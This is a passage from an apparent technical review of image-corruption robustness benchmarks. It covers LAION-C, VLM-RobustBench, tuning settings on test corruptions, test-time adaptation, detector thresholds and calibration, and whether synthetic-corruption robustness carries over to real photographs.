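They started with a larger pool of corruptions that targeted texture, colour or edges. In early tests, current models handled the simpler ones well, so the team chose corruptions that were hard for models and varied in difficulty for people. They tuned the top severity level until either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, did no better than chance, and set the other levels so that accuracy fell gradually. Even level 1 can be severe, with stickers covering about 66% of the object, compared with 92% at level 5.

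The images come from ImageNet's validation set, grouped into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. Each category has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears under six corruptions at five severity levels, for a total of 131,040 test images. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

For comparison, 19 students took the same kind of test in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw 600 corrupted images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds after each image to click on a category. The practice rounds used other corruptions so that the students couldn't get used to the tested ones in advance. Each student worked on only two corruptions, so about six people saw each corruption, and "best person" in the next table refers to more than one student.

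The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels. EVA-G and ViT-H are very large vision transformers. ViT-H was trained on two billion LAION images and then trained further on ImageNet. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, and the table uses their 2024 versions.

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
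|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| ViT-H | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
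| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

On ImageNet-C, the tested models' average accuracy stayed above or close to 60% and declined little as severity rose. On LAION-C, the 16 vision models in the main results averaged 41%, with scores from 19% to 67.5%. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. If there are no ties, this means that about 83% of model pairs have the same order on both benchmarks. ImageNet-C is therefore still a useful guide to which models are better, but it is unreliable for close comparisons.

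The best models beat the best people on average, mostly because of the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. People did about as well as the best models on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images. The models also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured agreement with

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right half the time, for example, $p_e$ is 0.5, and agreement on 65% of images gives κ = 0.3. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45. The team suspects that models identify some heavily covered objects from the visible background. GPT-4o often failed on stickers by naming something in the pasted patches.

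### How unfamiliar is LAION-C?

The lower scores on LAION-C don't prove that web-trained models do well on ImageNet-C because they saw similar corruptions in training. Li and colleagues treat difficulty as a sign of unfamiliarity, but they chose corruptions partly for their difficulty and set the top severity level so that accuracy fell to chance. Mintun and colleagues had matched ImageNet-C-bar to ImageNet-C in difficulty, but Li and colleagues did not do this for LAION-C, so its scores may be lower partly because its images are harder.

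They also compared the datasets with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is small if two sets of images produce similar features in a network. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, which suggests that LAION-C's images are less like typical web images than ImageNet-C's are. But FID compares whole collections, so a few hundred thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of pictures would barely change it. The glitch operator is modelled on a public program for making glitch art, and people have probably posted pictures made that way. LAION-C's corruptions are therefore better described as rare online than as absent.

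Better evidence of unfamiliarity comes from training ViT-H on the six corruptions, using about 336,000 corrupted images made from ImageNet's training set. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. On the most severe vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Those pictures clearly contained enough information to identify the object, and the original model had not learned how to use it. On the most severe mosaics, accuracy reached only 47.7%, so some of the difficulty there probably comes from missing information. (The paper's figures for shapes and stickers are less certain, because its breakdown by level doesn't match the averages.)

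This experiment also shows that exposure to corruptions can improve a model's score by about 30 percentage points, even when the model has already trained on two billion images. If ImageNet-C's corruptions are common in LAION, a web-trained model may have had a similar advantage on that benchmark.

The results are also evidence that ViT-H's robustness extends beyond familiar corruptions. It scored 37 points higher than ResNet-50 on corruptions that neither model is likely to have trained on much, although its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was only 7 points higher. But the two models differ in size and design as well as in training data. Of two ViT-B models with almost the same clean accuracy, the one trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while the one trained on LAION scored 36.4%. This suggests that web data isn't the main cause of ViT-H's advantage,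 though this comparison isn't clean either, because the LAION model divides images into coarser patches.

Training methods can also resemble a test corruption. EVA-G learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help it with shapes and stickers. But BEiT-v2-L, which learned in a similar way, scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

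### Vision-language models and mild glass blur

Newer models that answer questions about images still have large weaknesses on some ImageNet-C corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. All have publicly available weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. The main comparisons cover nine of the models, excluding two that generate extended reasoning before they answer.

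The benchmark changes the image in 49 ways and leaves the question the same. Of these changes, 42 come at low, middle and high severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

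To see how much the models needed the images, Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without them. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They use this difference to express the damage from a corruption as a share of the benefit of having the image:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}}},$$

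where $A$ is accuracy. At 100%, the corrupted picture is no more useful than no picture.

For a typical model, 65 to 90% of low-severity corruption settings lowered MMBench accuracy by at most one point. But low-severity glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points, more than most corruptions did at high severity. A severe reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points.

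The largest losses came from upsampling, which enlarges an image by filling in new pixels, and from elastic distortion. On MMBench, high-severity upsampling removed 65.6% of the benefit of having the image, and high-severity elastic distortion removed 53.8%. The largest loss for any single model was 34 points. Models were generally much more robust to noise and compression, though this varied by family. Severe shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1. Model size was a poor predictor of robustness, since the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models had the same share of severe failures.

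Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity predicts difficulty poorly. Glass blur did more harm at low severity than at middle or high severity, but it may be a flawed example. They set their own severity levels, and if the glass blur levels are out of order, as ImageNet-C's partly are, some of the reversal could come from the labels rather than the models, though the 8-point loss would remain.

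Some of the other losses may be artefacts of scoring. Flipping images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, mirroring them by 6.9, and inverting their colours by 10.1. These changes can alter the right answer to a question about position or colour, but the answer key stayed the same. On MMMU-Pro, differences of a point or two may be due to chance, because a single score based on 532 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

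The pattern partly fits the exposure explanation. Compressed and noisy pictures are common online, and the models handle them well, whereas glass blur and elastic distortion are probably rare. But enlarged pictures are common too, and upsampling did the most damage. Saxena and colleagues instead suggest that glass blur, elastic distortion and upsampling disturb the small patches that vision transformers divide an image into. They did not test this explanation or examine the models' training data.

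### How to separate competence from exposure

The most direct experiment would apply the 2024 style study's method to corruptions. Researchers would remove images with one corruption from a web dataset, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on a random sample of the same size. If the first model did much worse on that corruption but equally well on clean images, the difference would measure the effect of exposure. If both models did equally well on the corruption, broader competence would be the better explanation.

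Filtering out noisy photographs might also remove other useful images, such as night scenes. A third model, trained with a known number of the corrupted pictures put back, would control for this and show how many examples are needed. Pixelation might be a good corruption to start with, since its square blocks are easier to detect than slight blur.

Testing on rare corruptions takes less compute because it doesn't require training a large model from scratch. But to measure transfer, the test must compare models that differ only in training data, and it must use rare and common corruptions that are equally hard for a model known to have trained on neither.

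## Were settings and thresholds chosen on the test corruptions?

Researchers have often chosen training settings by comparing scores on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C, then reported results on the same test set. This can fit a model to the test corruptions even if it never trained on them. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each with a different noise strength and none on fog, then tests them all on fog and publishes the best one. That model's fog score probably overstates how well it would do on a corruption that wasn't used to choose it. The same problem can arise after training if a developer uses the test corruptions to set the score above which a system raises an alarm.

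### Which images decided the noise strength

Rusak and colleagues picked their candidate noise strengths from nine values inspired by the noise in ImageNet-C. They compared the resulting models' accuracy on ImageNet-C, with and without its noise corruptions, and chose σ = 0.5 because it did best. This value is stronger than any noise in the benchmark, so they did not simply copy a test setting, but they still chose it using test scores. They also used it to set the length of the noise in their adversarial noise training.

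They also found that σ = 0.5 worked best on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. A developer who tuned the noise on digits would therefore have chosen about the same strength for photographs. This suggests that the value isn't specific to ImageNet-C, although the two benchmarks share some types of corruption.

Kireev and colleagues used the 15 test corruptions to choose the main setting of every method, including the noise strength on CIFAR-10, for which they tried five values. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they tried eight limits on the length of the change. If the best value was at the end of the range, they usually extended it and tried again. They cite the AugMix, AdvProp and adversarial noise training papers as earlier work that chose settings this way.

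Picking the best of several scores raises the result partly through luck. If $k$ settings are equally good and their measured scores vary randomly with standard deviation $\tau$, the best score will exceed the true value by an average of about 1.16$\tau$ for $k=5$ and 1.42$\tau$ for $k=8$. When Kireev and colleagues repeated one of their methods three times on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points. With that much variation, picking the best of five to eight settings would add only 0.2 to 0.3 points through luck, compared with the 8.8 points that adversarial training gained on CIFAR-10.

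On ImageNet-100, however, adversarial training with a limit on how much each pixel value can change gained only 0.2 points, after a search over eight limits. If scores vary as much there as on CIFAR-10, chance alone could explain that gain.

A larger risk is that the best setting for these 15 corruptions is wrong for others. The published CIFAR-10-C scores for each adversarial training limit allow a rough test of this. The next table shows what would happen, with accuracies in per cent, if a developer chose the limit using only some of the corruptions and then tested the model on the rest.

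| Corruptions used for choosing | Limit chosen | Accuracy on the rest | Best possible on the rest | Ordinary training on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | 0.2 | 82.2 | 85.0 | about 83 |
| Weather and digital | 0.05 | 78.5 | 83.7 | 65.4 |

A developer who chose the limit using only noise and blur would lose almost 3 points on the other corruptions and end up slightly below ordinary training, mainly because of fog and contrast. The published limit, 0.1, is a compromise that does fairly well on both halves, but it was chosen using both halves.

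### Why the validation corruptions are a weak safeguard

Kireev and colleagues also checked their choices of setting using the four validation corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate), for three forms of adversarial training on both datasets. The validation corruptions led to the same setting as the test corruptions in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the setting changed but the test accuracy did not.

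This is good evidence that luck in the search did not inflate those results much. It is weaker evidence about new corruptions, because speckle noise resembles the noises in the test set and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Kireev and colleagues find the agreement unsurprising, since the validation and test corruptions belong to the same categories and the search covered a single number. The check also left out Gaussian noise training, where the resemblance matters most because speckle noise would favour a model that had learned to handle noise, even if it had learned nothing about fog.

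Researchers have also trained models on validation corruptions, as Rusak and colleagues did with speckle noise. The benchmark's rule allows this, but speckle noise is then no longer an independent check on their model.

They bracketed scores if a model had trained on a test corruption or on noise they considered too similar. They didn't bracket scores for models trained on adversarial noise in 3-by-3 clumps, arguing that it was different enough from the test noises. Kireev and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that the noise generator passes some Gaussian noise through to its output. They also warned that removing Gaussian noise from the test doesn't make the comparison fair, because training on it also affects results on the other noises.

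Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruption robustness as a learning problem. Developers normally fit a model to training examples, choose settings on validation examples and measure the result on test examples. In this proposal, the augmentations are the training examples and the corruptions are the test examples. There are very few of either, since ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption and several augmentation methods combine only about ten operations. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend dividing corruptions into a validation set and a test set that are unlike each other. Both sets would use the same ImageNet photographs so that only the corruptions would differ.

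The results for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 show how small a sample 15 corruptions is. The average gain was about 10 points, but the gains on individual corruptions had a standard deviation of 11.6 points. If the 15 corruptions were independent draws from all possible ones, the standard error of the average gain would be

$$\frac{11.6}{\sqrt{15}}\approx 3.0\text{ points}.$$

By comparison, the standard error of an accuracy measured on 50,000 photographs is about 0.2 points. The real uncertainty about new corruptions is probably greater than 3 points, because corruptions come in families, so 15 of them provide less information than 15 independent draws.

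A developer could choose settings on ImageNet-C and report the final score on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions Mintun and colleagues selected to differ from those in ImageNet-C. A developer could also split the corruptions using the six groups that Laugros and colleagues found. In either case, similar corruptions such as shot noise and speckle noise belong on the same side of the split.

Settings chosen with a split like this will often not be the best ones for the test set, as in the table above. The reported result should include this drop in performance, because users who meet an unexpected corruption will experience it too. If developers keep comparing methods on the test set and publishing the winners, it becomes another validation set and loses its value as a test.

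### Seen and unseen disturbances in driving

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, separated training and test corruptions more strictly. They studied self-driving systems that combine six camera views into an overhead map of the scene. RESBev is an added module that predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction with information from the current images, which may be corrupted.

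The module was trained on five disturbances and tested on those and five others, at three severity levels each. The table places similar disturbances side by side. An attack here is a small change to the images, calculated to cause errors.

| Seen in training | Unseen in training |
|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD attacks | C&W attack |
| Fog | Snow |
| Brightening | Darkening |
| Lost frames, replaced with frames from other cameras | Crashed cameras, with their images blacked out |
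| – | Noise |

The next table shows how well four systems located vehicles, with and without the module. The score is the percentage of the combined predicted and actual vehicle areas where the two overlap. The last column is the gain on unseen disturbances divided by the gain on seen ones.

| System | Seen, without and with | Unseen, without and with | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 10.0, 29.0 | 9.2, 28.8 | 103% |
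| SimpleBEV | 15.5, 32.8 | 16.0, 33.1 | 99% |
| GaussianLSS | 16.1, 31.6 | 14.0, 31.7 | 114% |
| BEVFormer | 23.4, 38.8 | 24.6, 39.5 | 97% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the module learned how traffic scenes change over time instead of overfitting to particular corruptions. This conclusion is weakened because four of the five unseen disturbances closely resemble seen ones. Noise is the exception and therefore the best test. LSS improved from 8.6 to 28.3 on noise, about as much as on the others.

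With the module, LSS scored between 28.2 and 28.5 on each of the seven non-attack disturbances at every severity level. The way the module works may explain why these scores vary so little. A version that only predicted the map, without using the current images, scored 26.7 on the seen disturbances, compared with 29.0 for the full module. Most of the score therefore comes from a prediction that the current corruption can't affect. But the full module must also get useful information from corrupted images, because its score fell by only about 2% over a sequence of 50 corrupted frames.

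The protocol still has no disturbances set aside for choosing settings. Zhuo and colleagues had to choose several, including the weight of each part of the training loss and how often the earlier frame was clean. If scores on the five unseen disturbances guided any of those choices, the disturbances were unseen only in training. The team also set the test's severity levels to avoid excessive drops in performance. A stronger protocol would use separate groups of disturbances for training, validation and testing, and would keep similar ones, such as lost frames and crashed cameras, in the same group.

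### Models that adjust themselves in use

Choosing settings is harder in test-time adaptation, because the images that the model learns from have no labels. It needs another signal, and a common one is the entropy of its prediction,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability it gives to category $c$. Entropy is low when the model is confident. With two categories, a 90–10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33 and a 60–40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts the model's normalisation layers after each batch of images to reduce this entropy.

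The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. If it is too small, the model barely adapts. If it is too large, a few wrong guesses can ruin the model, because reducing entropy makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. In the worst case, the model assigns every image to the same category with complete confidence. Its entropy is then zero, but its accuracy is only 1% if there are 100 equally common categories.

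An entropy threshold is meant to prevent this by making the model learn only from images with low-entropy predictions. With 1,000 categories, entropy ranges from 0 to ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a developer might set the threshold at 2.8. The best value depends on the corruption. Severe blur tends to raise entropy, so a low threshold could exclude almost every image, while a high one would admit many wrong predictions.

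In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy methods lose when developers can't use test labels to choose settings. They compared seven methods on five datasets. For most methods, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each adjustment over to the next). They tried eight more combinations each for EATA and SAR, which filter out unreliable images and have additional settings.

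They then compared several ways of choosing among the combinations:

- **All test labels:** take the combination with the highest accuracy on the test images. This is impossible in real use but gives an upper limit.
- **100 test labels:** do the same with 100 randomly chosen test images.
- **Clean images:** after adaptation, measure accuracy on images like those in the original training set.
- **Another dataset:** use the settings that work best on a different labelled test set.
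- **Entropy:** take the combination with the most confident predictions.
- **Consistency:** take the one whose predictions change least when the images are altered slightly.
- **Density:** take the one that groups images with similar predictions most closely in the network's features.

Without adaptation, the model's accuracy was 53.6% on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-category counterpart of CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Clean images | Another dataset | Entropy | Consistency | Density |
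|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 5.3 | 59.6 | 40.8 |
| EATA | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 21.0 | 58.6 | 39.4 |
| SAR | 60.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 45.7 | 11.7 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| AdaContrast | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 38.0 | 64.4 |
| MEMO | 61.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 60.7 |

The loss depends greatly on how the developer chooses settings. On this dataset, choosing them on clean images loses at most 0.7 points compared with using test labels. TENT loses 55 points when settings are chosen for the lowest entropy, because TENT already minimises entropy and a collapsed model can have the lowest value. SAR loses 14 points with settings taken from another dataset, which leaves it worse than no adaptation.

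MEMO loses at most 2 points under any of these strategies. It adapts to each image separately and then resets its weights, so errors can't build up. This requires much more computation.

A hundred labelled images are enough to reject a model that has collapsed, which prevents the largest losses, although an accuracy of 60% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 5 points. Cygert and colleagues found that only strategies with some supervision, from a few labelled test images or from the original training data, worked consistently well across all the conditions they tested.

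Using all the test labels also affects which method appears best. EATA ranked second overall under that strategy and TENT sixth, but TENT did better than EATA under four of the five strategies that used no test labels. A method with more combinations to try has more chances of a high score when the best one is chosen using test labels.

Cygert and colleagues observed that the consistency strategy worked fairly well for methods that minimise entropy, and the density strategy for methods that train for consistent predictions. Matching strategies to methods this way usually lost a few percentage points. But they found the pattern by comparing results on the test sets, so it needs checking on new data. It also failed under harder conditions, such as longer sequences of images.

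None of these comparisons fully tests adaptation to unfamiliar corruptions. For CIFAR-100-C, "another dataset" meant ImageNet-C, which has different photographs but the same types of corruption. The consistency strategy alters images with noise and blur, which are also in the test, and three of the adaptation methods use augmentations that overlap with it. A developer can therefore choose settings that suit the test corruptions without using the test labels.

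### A threshold that stops working

Many systems need a decision threshold after training. For example, a hypothetical detector might give each image a score and flag it as AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. On clean images, its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for real photographs and 2 for AI-generated images. A threshold of 1.645 falsely flags 5% of the real photographs and catches 64% of the generated images.

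Now suppose blur lowers every score by 1. At the same threshold, the detector catches only 26% of the generated images, and false alarms fall to 0.4%. If a researcher uses the blurred test images to reset the threshold to 0.645, detection returns to 64% and false alarms to 5%, so the blur appears to have done no harm.

The area under the curve, or AUC, hides the failure too. It is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The difference between two such scores has mean 2 and variance 2, so

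$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.92,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering both scores by 1 leaves their difference unchanged, so the AUC is 0.92 with or without blur. This does show that the detector can still tell the two kinds of image apart, but not that it will do so at the threshold already in use.

The next table gives results for three ways of setting the threshold in this example. The second way uses milder validation blur, which lowers every score by 0.5. All rates are in per cent.

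| Images used to set the threshold | Threshold | Clean: false alarms | Clean: detection | Blurred: false alarms | Blurred: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.645 | 5 | 64 | 0.4 | 26 |
| Mild validation blur | 1.145 | 13 | 80 | 1.6 | 44 |
| Blurred test images | 0.645 | 26 | 91 | 5 | 64 |

No single threshold gives 5% false alarms on both clean and blurred images. The threshold that restores detection under blur falsely flags 26% of clean photographs. A system could use a different threshold for each condition, but it would have to recognise the blur first. The test would then need to include errors in recognising blur.

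Other common measures can improve when a detector catches far fewer generated images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are AI-generated. With the original threshold, the detector catches 64 of them and raises 495 false alarms when the images are clean, but catches 26 and raises about 40 false alarms when they are blurred. Overall accuracy rises from 94.7% to 98.9%, and the share of alarms that are correct rises from 11% to 39%, although the detector now misses about three-quarters of the generated images.

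Calculating one AUC for clean and blurred images together would reveal part of the problem. In this example, with equal numbers of each, the AUC falls by 0.02 to 0.90 because some blurred generated images score below clean real ones. That drop gives little idea of how many more images the detector misses.

### Thresholds in real evaluations

Ordinary image classification mostly avoids this problem because it picks the category with the highest score, so a corruption that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the answer. Object detectors need a threshold in use to decide which possible objects to report, but researchers usually score them by mean average precision, which combines results across thresholds. Becker and colleagues used this measure in their 2026 tests of YOLOv10-m on corrupted photographs. Their results show how well the detector ranked its detections, but not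 how many objects it would miss at a threshold chosen using clean images.

The vehicle maps in *RESBev* have the opposite problem. The overlap score depends on the cut-off above which parts of the map count as vehicles. At the mildest level of darkening, which reduces pixel values by 15%, SimpleBEV's overlap score fell from 55.7 to 21.0. This could happen if the system's internal scores fell overall, even if vehicles still scored higher than empty road. Zhuo and colleagues report no ranking measure for this task, so the cause remains unclear.

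The results for 3D object detection use the nuScenes detection score, half of which is mean average precision. BEVFormer's score fell from 51.8 on clean images to 26.7 on darkened ones. A shifted threshold can't explain that drop, so darkening must have made the detections themselves worse.

Some classifiers also abstain, which means they withhold an answer when their confidence is below a threshold. This works only if confidence remains a good guide to accuracy. Kireev and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compares the two in each:

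$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. They also tried to correct the confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's output scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its answers.

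They chose $T$ on clean images so that the corrupted ones would stay unseen, a stricter rule than the one they followed for training settings. The clean images were the standard test photographs, from which the corrupted versions also come, but fitting a single number to thousands of images leaves little room for overfitting. Here are the results on corrupted images, in per cent:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | After scaling on clean images |
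|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 74.6 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, noise on half the images | 85.0 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 86.6 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 47.5 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-100, Fast PAT | 45.2 | 8.0 | 12.7 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a calibration error of 2.9% on clean images. On corrupted images, its accuracy was 74.6% and its calibration error was 16.6%, so its average confidence could have been as high as 91%. The average was probably close to that, since all the CIFAR-10 models tended to be overconfident. A user who trusted that confidence would expect about 9 mistakes in 100 answers but see about 25.

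Adjusting confidence with a $T$ chosen on clean images reduced the error in most cases, but much of it remained. For Fast PAT, a form of adversarial training based on LPIPS, the adjustment increased the error. Choosing $T$ on the corrupted images would have hidden this failure.

Calibration error doesn't show how an abstaining system would behave at a particular threshold. To measure that, researchers would need to choose the threshold on clean or validation images, then report how many images the system answers at that threshold, and how many of those answers are wrong, for each corruption and severity level.

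## Does robustness to synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs?

Robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to some real photographs but not to others. Training methods that helped with software-made blur also helped with blurry photographs from the web. But in one controlled experiment, two of the same methods did not help with photographs taken with varied camera settings. Most of this evidence comes from comparing many models' scores on synthetic and real images, which is less direct than, for example, training a model on synthetic fog and testing it on real fog.

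### Separating robustness from accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to synthetic corruptions carried over little or not at all to real photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven "natural distribution shifts", which are sets of unaltered images that differ from ImageNet's test photographs. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The other four use video frames, and two of those score a model by its worst answer among neighbouring frames.

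A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs usually does better on new ones too. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one. The function $\beta$ gives the new-set accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimated it by fitting a line to 78 models that had no special robustness training, after a logit transformation of the accuracies.

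Suppose Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the new one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with the same standard accuracies score 68% and 78% on the new set, Model A's effective robustness is +7 points and Model B's is −2, even though Model B scores higher on both sets.

By this measure, most robustness methods gave no benefit on the natural shifts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The main exception was training on much larger datasets, but it helped only slightly, at best reducing the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

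Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on the newly collected datasets better than accuracy under most other corruptions did. However, models trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on these datasets. A corruption can therefore be useful for testing a model even if training on it doesn't help.

These results are strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness. They are weaker evidence about real corruptions, because none of the seven shifts isolates blur, noise or bad weather. Carry-over is also hard to detect on ImageNetV2. Standard accuracy predicts ordinary models' scores on it almost perfectly, and the largest effective robustness among the more accurate models was about 2 points, so there was little variation for corruption robustness to explain.

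### Real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested models on real blur. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They compared the models' error rates on these photographs with their average error rates on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. All the models in the table are ResNet-50s, and the figures are error rates in per cent.

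| Training | Clean ImageNet | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Every method that reduced error on synthetic blur also reduced it on real blur, and adversarial training did worse on both. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error on both. Its error on clean images was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, so its 7-point gain on real blur can't come from better general accuracy. This answers Taori and colleagues' main objection to comparing raw scores.

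The gains were smaller on real photographs, however. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by about 20 points on synthetic blur but by 7 on real blur, and AugMix alone reduced it by 11 points on synthetic blur and 4.3 on real blur. Some of the difference may be due to things other than blur, because a photograph labelled "blurry" may also be dark or show its subject from an odd angle, and there is no sharp version to compare it with. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise could be due to chance, but the 7-point gain is unlikely to be.

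Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness. The experiment supports this for blur, but not yet for the benchmark's other kinds of corruption. The benefit of varied augmentation carried over to real blurry photographs. The experiment didn't test training on synthetic blur, because AugMix and DeepAugment were designed to leave out ImageNet-C's corruptions.

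### Different photographs, different answers

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different real images. Hendrycks and colleagues also found changes that augmentation did not help with. In one test, they trained models to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs. The ordinary model's error rose from 27.2% on North American shops to 56.7% on French ones, and AugMix reduced the French figure by only 1 percentage point. They conclude that no method they evaluated improved robustness consistently.

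Taori and colleagues found a clear benefit from DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic images that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced. The combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. Both teams therefore have evidence that augmentation can help with real images whose textures differ from those of ordinary photographs.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity between synthetic and real corruptions could explain the disagreement. If a real corruption changes a network's features in much the same way as a synthetic one, robustness should carry over, and otherwise it probably won't. They did not test this on real corruptions. The Flickr photographs would have been hard to use because the similarity measure requires a clean and a corrupted version of each image. They also propose searching for synthetic corruptions that are as similar as possible to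 real ones.

### Photographs with controlled camera settings

ImageNet-ES provides such pairs. To make it, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings:

- ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light. A high value brightens the photograph but can add noise.
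- Shutter speed, which controls how long the sensor collects light. A slow shutter brightens the photograph and blurs anything that moves.
- Aperture, the size of the lens opening. A wide one lets in more light but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus.

The result was 202,000 photographs. Half the original pictures were photographed for training, with 64 combinations of manual settings, and the other half for testing, with 27. Each picture was also photographed with automatic exposure.

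Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways. In three of them, they replaced half the training images with camera photographs, leaving out those too distorted to identify. The basic colour changes were colour jitter, solarising and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). All accuracies are percentages on the same 200 categories.

| Augmentation | Camera photographs in training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
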